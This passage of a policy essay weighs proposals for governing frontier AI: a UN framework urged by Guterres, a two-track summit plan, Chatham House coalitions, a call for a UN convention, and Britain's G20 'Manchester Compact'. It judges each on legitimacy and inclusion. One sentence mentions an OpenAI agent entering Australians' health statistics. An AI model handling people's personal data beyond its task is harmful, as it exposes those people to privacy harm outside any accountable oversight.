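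The argument is strong against a world regulator that could overrule Congress, but weaker against a treaty, which elected governments choose to join and can leave. National accountability also has a gap, because American voters can punish a government that exposes them to danger but have little reason to punish one that exposes Australians, whose health statistics an OpenAI agent had entered. Domestic oversight is weak for now, too. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, describes American regulators as unlikely to intervene and says the companies had agreed in September to a voluntary safety code at a meeting with President Trump.

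### Proposals to join the two routes

Several proposals would keep the speed of small groups and borrow the UN's authority. They differ mainly in when the other states enter.

In a memo, Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the AI summits into two tracks. Track 1, on the governance of advanced AI, would admit countries by criteria such as AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation, and would include the leading companies. Track 2, on AI in the public interest, would be open to a wider set of countries. Track 1 members would choose the hosts, set their own agenda and form the committee that helps decide whom to invite to Track 2. They also recommend regular engagement with the UN to make the summit series more legitimate, for instance by aligning calendars and sharing information.

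Known criteria would be fairer than a host's private list, and China would meet nearly any version of them, so the group would be less Western than the one in Paris. But sharing information with the UN would only tell other states what the core group is doing, without giving them a way to change it. A separate track for the benefits of AI also doesn't help a government that has views on the dangers. The proposal would be much easier to defend if Track 2 members could put items on the Track 1 agenda and vote on the entry criteria.

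Chatham House prefers many small coalitions, linked through the UN, to one core group. Governments, researchers and companies could agree on a method for testing models or labelling AI-generated images, and others could adopt it. Developers in poorer countries would then prove compliance once instead of paying for certification in every market. This would make compliance cheaper, but those who adopted the rules later would still have no say in writing them. Aneja and Gupta would instead start with permanent regional meetings that have the money and mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities.

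Türkiye's President Erdoğan told the UN General Assembly in September that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue, and called for faster work on an "International Artificial Intelligence Convention", according to the Turkish report *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026). The setting suggests a UN treaty, though he did not specify the forum. A convention negotiated by all states would meet the standard of state consent better than any other proposal, and would give every state a part in the drafting.

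The UN's convention on cybercrime suggests how long a UN treaty on frontier AI might take. The General Assembly opened the process in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, over American and European opposition, and adopted the text without a vote five years later. A divided opening vote need not prevent a treaty, but five years is a long time in AI. A convention without the United States would also not cover most of the companies it was meant to govern.

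At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop within a year an inclusive, "principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must also be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

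The meeting in Barbados is evidence that small states care about more than access to AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports Prime Minister Mia Mottley as saying that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Together, these requests resemble the bargain that brought China and India into the ozone treaty, in which poorer countries accepted controls and richer ones paid towards the cost.

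Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. AFP called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete. Still, the Assembly has adopted non-binding frameworks of principles before, and the Dialogue's second meeting, in May 2027, is an obvious place to discuss a draft. The difficulty will be independent oversight, which the United States has rejected whenever an international body would do the overseeing.

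Britain's "Manchester Compact" would go through the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Burnham set out four principles on 30 November: humans keep control of AI and can intervene, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. He told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. According to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), the leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027. That is four days after Guterres's deadline.

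The G20 is a much better forum for a club rule than the group that signed in Paris. It includes the United States, China and India. Counting the countries in the EU and the African Union, it gives some representation to 96 of the UN's 193 members, with nearly four-fifths of the world's people. Britain would also find some support there. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI and said that humans must always remain responsible for decisions, Deccan Herald reported.

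The other 97 members have no seat, including Barbados and Pakistan, whose governments made two of the clearest demands for a say in the rules. Membership also depends partly on the host. After boycotting the Johannesburg summit, President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. A British institute writes the standards, the G20 amends them, and everyone else receives them, which is the order of drafting that critics of clubs fear. Burnham told MPs that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and was using its "convening role", but he also said that his principles drew on recent conversations with the leading AI companies, so those companies were heard before most governments.

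The G20 works by consensus, so the Compact can contain only what Washington accepts. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that all the members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation in September. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) says the framework favours existing regulators over new ones and that large differences over oversight and safety remain unresolved. Burnham's principles do not require a new regulator, which leaves some room for agreement, but those differences concern independent checks. Britain has also put off its own AI law until after the international talks, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will be asking other governments to accept checks that it has not yet made compulsory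 at home.

The press release does not mention the UN. Britain could make up for much of this by taking its draft standards to the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, six months before Manchester, and publishing what it changed as a result. Governments outside the G20 would then have a chance to alter the text before the leaders adopt it. If Britain waits until afterwards, those governments can only endorse the text or decline to.
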